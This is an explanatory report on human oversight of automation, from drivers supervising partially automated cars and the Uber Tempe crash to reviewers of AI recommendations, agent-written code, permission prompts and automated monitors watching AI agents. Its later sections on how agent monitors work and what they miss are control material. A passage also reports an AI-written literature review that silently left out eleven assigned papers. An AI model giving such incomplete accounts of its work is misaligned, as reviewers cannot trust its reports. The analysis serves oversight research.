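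Take-over researchers often time separately when drivers look at the road, when they put their hands on the wheel and when they intervene. A driver can do the first two and still not know what is about to happen. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead also has to realise that the automation will not brake for it, and cannot tell this from the view through the windscreen or the feel of the wheel until very late.

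*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities beforehand did not prevent these crashes either.

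Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch in expectations. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, people saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. They conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists someone who is actively driving.

A test track may exaggerate the effect, since people might assume that Volvo would not let them get hurt, and hitting a garbage bag is not very dangerous. But the experiment also made supervision easier in some ways than it is in everyday driving. The drivers had received explicit instructions and had supervised the car for only half an hour, while commuters may have months of uneventful driving behind them.

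Investigators often use "inattention" both for drivers who aren't watching the road and for drivers who are watching but expect the car to cope. The result separates these two problems, and a camera that detects a wandering gaze can help only with the first.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, but during tests a person in the driver's seat had to watch the road constantly, as in a Level 2 car.

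The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the test driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object | Was looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Was looking down |
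| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
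| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but did not work out where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to expect them.

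Uber had suppressed braking to stop the car from making violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Nothing alerted Vasquez when the suppression began. When the one-second suppression ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software did not brake hard, even to reduce the impact. If the brakes had reached the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software predicted the collision, the car would have hit Herzberg at under 20 miles an hour. In practice the car would have slowed less, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

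Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards that spot. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

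The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. It concluded that such a driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That conclusion seems fair, since the average take-over time in Level 2 experiments was 2.14 seconds, but the margin was small enough that even a good supervisor might have been too late.

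### The company's choices

Uber had removed several other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode because the car's radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. This estimate is favourable because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in separate track tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the system also avoided a dummy or slowed the car considerably.

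Until autumn 2017, two people sat in each Uber test car, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Besides recording events, the second person might have seen a pedestrian or objected to the driver watching a television show.

The company filmed its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still found 18 drivers breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Other violations probably went unnoticed, since supervisors usually checked only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received an award for her performance.

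The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

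Complacency only partly explains Vasquez's behavior. She checked the road too rarely, and uneventful trips may have encouraged this, but she also deliberately broke a simple rule by putting on a television show. An employer can detect that kind of breach with a camera, while subtler lapses are much harder to prevent. The NTSB's statement that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation is too broad given the airline record, but it is reasonable for one person alone in a car at night.

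When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing emergency braking in its own system, and reduced the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. Most of these changes helped the car or the company catch a driver's lapse, and did not depend on the driver trying harder.

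Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. According to ABC15, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Only the person in the car faced criminal charges, which fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. However, she could have prevented the crash, and the NTSB openly criticised her employer.

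### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers use two main methods to check whether a driver is supervising. A sensor in the steering column can detect the slight force of a hand on the wheel, and a camera can follow the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally switch off the assistance or slow down.

The steering sensor is a poor measure of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with a light touch may trigger a warning. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the trial version of its more capable Full Self-Driving. One missed several prompts while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car switched the system off. Another found it hard to show that they had their hands on the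 wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

Cameras come closer to measuring a driver's attention, but the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study would have passed a camera test. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 of them poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings covered how well each system was designed to monitor the driver and respond to inattention, not crash rates.

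IIHS also followed 14 people who used Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to its reminders before these escalated, but generally did not stop doing other things. A reminder can thus train people to give the response the sensor detects while their attention is elsewhere. Reminders are still useful if they interrupt dangerously long glances away from the road. A lock-out gives drivers a stronger reason to pay attention.

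Another proposal reverses the roles. The person drives while a camera monitors them for distraction, and the automation takes control only when they look away for too long. This resembles the Fitts report's advice to have machines monitor people. Drivers stay in practice and do not have to supervise the automation for long periods, but they lose most of the comfort that leads people to buy partial automation.

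### What regulators and courts decided

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's reminders to drivers. The following April, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ended an investigation of several hundred Autopilot crashes. The agency had found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and judged that Tesla's checks on driver attention had been too weak for a system that people could use so freely. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed.

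NHTSA also had concerns about Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, and extended an investigation of it in January 2025 after fatal collisions with stationary vehicles at night. Ford had designed the system's cruise control to ignore reported stationary objects at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid braking for things that weren't there. Uber had suppressed braking for the same reason. Both designs leave the driver to deal with a hazard when the least time is available, without any warning that the system is not braking.

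In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as passing red lights or entering the wrong lane. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. One question was whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. This is a good question because even a driver who is watching closely has very little time to respond if a car that has waited correctly at a red light suddenly moves off.

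In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The Tesla, on Autopilot, had driven through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla had argued that he alone was to blame. It owed about $243 million, including punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

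The verdict shows that a warning to stay attentive may not protect a manufacturer that could have foreseen the misuse, but it settles responsibility for only one crash and does not measure how safe Autopilot is. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla changed its marketing and avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Better names may correct what buyers expect at first, but Victor and colleagues' results suggest that half an hour of good driving by the car can undo an explicit warning.

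### Do supervised systems reduce crashes?

Manufacturers argue that a person and a machine together are safer than a person alone, because the machine does not get tired or look at a phone, and the person can deal with situations that the machine handles badly. Tesla reported that in the second quarter of 2025 its cars had one crash for every 6.69 million miles with Autopilot in use, and one for every 963,000 miles without it. It gave the US average as one for every 702,000 miles. Tesla's Autopilot figure includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off within the five seconds before impact.

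These figures would be impressive if the miles were comparable. People mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians and far fewer crashes per mile. Suppose a system makes no difference at all, and that every car has 0.25 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.25 on other roads. If drivers use the system 90% on motorways, and do 30% of their other driving there, the crash rates are

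with the system: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.35 per million miles

without it: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.95 per million miles.

The useless system appears to make driving 2.7 times as safe. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and driver age, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

The comparison with the national average has further problems. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure includes many milder ones. The average American car is also older and lacks much of the safety equipment on a new Tesla. Drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain or roadworks, and those harder miles then count as manual driving.

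When a driver prevents a crash by taking over, that counts in the system's favour. This is fair if the claim is about supervised driving, which includes the driver, but it doesn't support a claim that the car would be safe without a driver supervising it.

A better comparison uses insurance and police data on cars of the same model with and without the system. IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published such studies of Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Some Nissans with the system crashed less often, but this was also true on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have used the steering assistance. Other differences between the cars, such as better headlights, were a more likely explanation.

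Partial automation may still affect crash rates, because the researchers knew which cars had the system but not when drivers used it. If people use it for 15% of their driving and it cuts crashes during that driving by 30%, total crashes fall by only 4.5%. A change that small, whether a decrease or an increase, is easy to miss. Manufacturers could do much to settle the question by giving independent researchers records of when the system was on, matched to road type, weather and the crashes that followed.

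The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. In IIHS's studies, cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking rear-ended the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. The driver keeps driving, and the system brakes when the driver fails to react.

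## People reviewing algorithms and AI agents, 2016 to 2026

A judge, benefits officer or radiologist who reviews a computer's recommendation usually has minutes to decide, while a driver who has to take over from a car may have two seconds. Little gets worse while the reviewer thinks. To correct a wrong recommendation, though, the reviewer still has to notice that it is wrong, understand why, and be willing to overrule it.

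Lawmakers have relied heavily on human reviewers. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts important decisions about people made without human involvement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and sets out what a human overseer must be able to do.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the company that provides it must enable them, as far as is appropriate, to do five things:

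- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour.
- Remain aware of possible automation bias, especially when the output is information or a recommendation for a human decision.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

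A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An amendment postponed these duties in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

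The five abilities resemble the steps of an intervention, which are noticing, understanding, choosing and acting. But Article 14 sets no standard for how often the overseer must succeed. A provider can easily prove that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to prove that people will press it when they should.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making people aware of it is enough, because the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause it. The provider controls the design, but the employer sets a reviewer's daily caseload. In the early experiments on automation bias, teaching students about the bias prevented only some of their errors, which supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt.

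For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because in those experiments a second student with the same aid did not help. But even separate reviewers may make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred photograph and know that the computer has flagged a match.

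### Can a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other official documents. Some restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency may be able to comply by having an official click "approve". Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition.

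Green first argues that most research shows people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. He then argues that, as a result, human review makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. Officials and the public worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or too rigid, but the law allows an agency to use it if a person reviews each decision. The review seems to address the worry, so the agency goes ahead. The reviewer then misses many of the errors and takes the blame for them in place of the agency and the company that sold the algorithm.

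This second argument depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 5% of benefit claims, and reviewers catch two-fifths of these errors, which leaves 3%. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule has reduced wrongful rejections from 5% to 3%. If officials would otherwise have decided the claims themselves and wrongly rejected 2%, the rule has increased them from 2% to 3%. Green shows that many policies allow agencies to use an algorithm on the condition that people review its decisions. It is harder to show how many agencies would have rejected the algorithm without that reassurance.

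The best reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies two. A person, unlike a computer, can be held to account, and can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. An official who is bad at spotting statistical errors may still realise that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, which the algorithm had no way of recording. Article 14 of the Act also describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so on paper oversight does not excuse a faulty system.

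The reply gives good reasons to keep a person involved, but no reason to treat that person as a safeguard against errors until someone has tested whether they catch them. Green does not want to remove people either. He proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, similarly complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

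### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Some of the best evidence about expert reviewers comes from medicine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
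|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even very experienced radiologists graded most of these images incorrectly. Every image the radiologists graded came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show exactly how many errors the suggestions caused. A wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart.

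In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, while those with unaltered advice scored 85%. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that awareness and training do not fully protect doctors from errors in AI advice.

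These experiments show what can happen when the AI is wrong, not whether doctors do better with it overall. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues ran a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 Swedish women. For one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. For the other, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

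The AI arrangement found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In 2026 the team reported how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings, a better test of what screening had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the AI arrangement was at least as good.

The trial is compatible with Dratsch's result. Radiologists may still have followed some of the AI's mistakes, but a system that is seldom wrong can find enough additional cancers to outweigh those mistakes. The Swedish team also changed the whole process and kept two human readers for the images most likely to show cancer.

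### When people add value

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments. After a small correction for sample size, people working with AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

The combination tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better. Two of the tasks they discuss show the pattern:

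| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A rough calculation shows why the second combination disappoints. A review is either real or fake, so if people's errors and the AI's errors are independent, both are right on 0.55 × 0.73 ≈ 40% of reviews. They disagree on about 48%, and the AI is right in 69% of those disagreements. A person who always gave way to the AI would therefore settle 69% of them correctly. To reach the combined score of 69%, people must have settled only about 60% correctly:

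(0.69 − 0.40) / 0.48 ≈ 0.60.

Reviewers can improve on a machine's results only if they know when to overrule it, which is difficult for someone who is barely better than chance at the task. People who recognise birds well are better able to judge when to overrule a machine on that task.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

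Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. The standard is also slightly too high, because the better of two groups in an experiment is partly better by luck. If three groups of 50 people had the same true performance, the better of the first two would on average appear about 0.08 standard deviations ahead of the third. That could explain some of the deficit, but probably not most of it. The results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of their agents' work themselves.

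They found better results where people and AI divided the work. The comparison was between studies, so other differences between them may explain the result. But it suggests that function allocation still matters, and that having a person check everything the AI produces is not the obvious default.

Average performance is also an incomplete test of an overseer. A person and an algorithm together could be slightly less accurate overall but still preferable if the person prevented the few disastrous errors. Experiments with a few dozen ordinary cases cannot show whether people do this.

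### Skills after working with AI

Reviewers can add value only while they keep their own skill. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The centres still did some examinations without the AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

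Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop fits Bainbridge's argument about unused skills, but the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain it. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors more hurried or tired. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unassisted rate beforehand and suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too.

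Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised more than 2,000 times. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the computer to mark a polyp, and searched less carefully when it was switched off. That habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a future reviewer most needs. The experiment covered one short session, so it does not show whether the AI users would have caught up.

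### Reviewing code that agents write

The reviewers described so far judged one recommendation at a time. An AI agent, a program usually built on a language model, instead carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a coding agent can read files, write a new feature, test it and propose the change with little help.

Programmers normally send a code change to a colleague as a "pull request", which the colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a software company whose technical head set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

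The company reached its target after ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left a written comment on 21%, down from 39%. An AI reviewer checked 84%, up from about 19%.

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures imply roughly:

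| Human review | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before. Code that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

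A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Spending less time on each change may also be sensible if an AI reviewer has already checked it. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow soon after an AI-written change. But these are short-term measures, which would miss security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so results may differ at other firms.

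Slow review limits how much a company gains from faster writing. Suppose writing takes 70% of the time needed to produce a change and review takes 30%. If AI makes writing ten times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7 times as fast.

Even instant writing could not raise this above 3.3. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to automate review or do less of it. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, human code review had become the bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic has an automated reviewer check every proposed change. In a test on the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, this reviewer would have caught about a third of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That makes it useful as an additional check but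 a poor replacement for a good human reviewer.

### Approving what agents do

Agents also take actions while they work, such as running commands or deleting files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before many of these actions. In March 2026 the company reported that users approved 93% of the requests.

Judging whether users were careless requires knowing how often they approved harmful requests, just as calculating a pilot's hit rate requires knowing which checks contained a fault. The overall approval rate is not enough. If 99% of the requests were harmless, users who approved 93% rejected many harmless ones. Still, after a long series of harmless requests, people have little reason to read the next one, and each approval interrupts other work.

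Many users stop approving each action individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an update from Anthropic in early 2026, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months.

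On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, these users have moved from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to closer to level 6 or 7, where it goes ahead unless someone steps in. The extra interruptions suggest that users are still paying attention, but do not show that they catch the actions that matter, and interrupting a run is no use if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. People who are good at working with agents may also be more likely to keep using them, which would make experience look more valuable than it is.

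Individual approval becomes impossible in a large organisation. In September 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If a person took ten seconds to approve each decision, a billion would take

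10,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 million hours,

or a month's work for more than 17,000 people. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, is not a helpful measure when nobody is expected to attend to each machine.

Anthropic uses automatic monitors instead. One checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in a billion. Another examines the agents' records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The second monitor flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

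The people who read those 50 cases are mainly supervising the monitors. They can see when a monitor raises a false alarm, but not what it misses. If one unflagged record in 100,000 contained a serious problem, a person who read 50 random unflagged records a week would need about 38 years, on average, to find one. A faster method is to give the monitor records with known problems and count how many it catches. This also avoids Bainbridge's objection to artificial faults, because the test doesn't involve the operators.

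The published block rate therefore measures how active the monitor is, not how well it works. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues had proposed tracking whether oversight keeps up as AI does more of the research on AI. For that purpose, the share of known problems the monitor catches would be more informative than the number of actions it blocks.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

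In 2023, forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Mica Endsley asked how well its warnings applied to AI. She concluded that they still held and added five ironies in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*:

- AI is still not very intelligent, although people use it for tasks that require intelligence.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the harder it is for people to understand.
- The more capable it is, the less people develop their own ways of compensating for its shortcomings.
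- The more intelligent it is, the more obscure its limits and biases are, so people find it harder to know when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how trustworthy it is.

The first of these has become outdated fastest. Agents can now do much more than they could in 2023, but their abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Someone who had worked with an agent only on the first kind of task would badly overestimate its ability on the second, a problem close to Endsley's fourth irony.

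These figures also show why research on rare faults applies only partly to AI agents. An airline pilot may never see a serious autopilot failure, whereas someone who gives agents hard research tasks sees them fail every day and gets regular practice at recognising bad work. But that person may see thousands of harmless commands before a dangerous one, so the evidence on vigilance and reliable machines applies much better to approving an agent's actions than to judging its finished work.

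The earlier findings on trust seem to apply to generative AI too. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office and professional workers about 936 tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. John Lee and Neville Moray had found a similar balance between trust and self-confidence in their simulated juice plant. The 2025 survey measured how much critical thinking people believed they had done, not how many errors they caught.

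Older research on take-overs is less directly relevant to agents that write documents or code, because the reviewer can usually leave the work for an hour, read a complete record of it, or undo it. But reviewers still have to rebuild their understanding of work they did not do. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute and colleagues describe how generative AI moves people from producing work to evaluating it, and link this to the loss of situation awareness found in earlier studies of automation. A programmer who uses AI to write code may spend much of the time saved working out how the code is supposed to function.

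Agents also change more often than most machines. A pilot can spend years learning one aircraft's modes, while a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The same model may handle one request well and a slightly different one badly. In earlier experiments, experience with a machine's failures made participants check it more carefully, but that experience is less useful if the next version fails in other ways.

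### Fluent work that is wrong

Wiener and Curry's pilots could at least see whether the number on a gauge was in the normal range, whereas a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. People who assess written work have often treated good writing as a sign of good thinking. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that AI has broken this connection and proposes that reviewers of scientific papers mostly ignore the prose. He reports no experiment, but his premise is hard to dispute now that anyone can produce polished text in seconds.

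Missing material is particularly easy to overlook. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes researchers who chose the papers for a review and had an AI system write it. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of the assigned papers. Sarter and Woods's pilots similarly had trouble noticing when indications disappeared from their display. In both cases, comparing the review or display with a list of what it should contain works better than reading or looking more carefully.

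Another remedy is to add AI reviewers, as the software company did. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers were useful, since 82% of the points that only they raised were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI.

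This matters when a company counts layers of checking, because a second reviewer who misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. When reviewers make the same criticisms, that is a reason to expect them to miss the same errors, though it doesn't prove that they do. Adding an AI reviewer therefore helps more when the first reviewer is human than when it is another AI.

### Work the reviewer could not do alone

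Bainbridge described the problem of monitoring a computer that makes better decisions than its operator. The problem is worst when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. A programmer who could not have written a sorting routine can still test whether it puts a list in order. But no quick test will show whether a long-term market forecast is right, or whether a program has a security flaw that nobody has thought of.

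Knowledge of the subject still helps. Anthropic found in its economic research that people who understood more about the work got better results from its coding agent. This is evidence against the hope that agents will let people supervise work they know nothing about.

One possible solution is to have AI systems help the reviewer. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges could not read. Two language models argued for different answers and could quote from the story, and the software showed the judges which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with about 60% without help. This is encouraging evidence that people can judge between answers to a question they could not answer themselves. But the answers were in the text and the judges could rely on the quotations, while many real disputes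 lack such evidence.

### Systems that explain themselves

Norman wanted automation to tell pilots what it was doing, as a first officer would. Language models can describe what they have done in ordinary words and answer questions about it. In Anthropic's usage data for the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

An explanation can also weaken a review. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI. Agents often submit code with an explanation of what it does and why. The researchers warn that reviewers may accept this explanation and then read the code to confirm it, instead of forming their own view. They applied methods for analysing industrial hazards and did not measure reviewers' behaviour,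 but their conclusion fits the experiments on wrong suggestions.

Research on AI explanations has produced mixed results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not the answer was right. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, although this finding came from comparing separate studies.

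Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a way to reconcile such findings in 2023. They had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, for instance by showing the path the AI had taken. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the answer. This suggests that someone reviewing a coding agent's work will gain more from a runnable test that failed before the change and passes after it than from a paragraph saying that the new code works.
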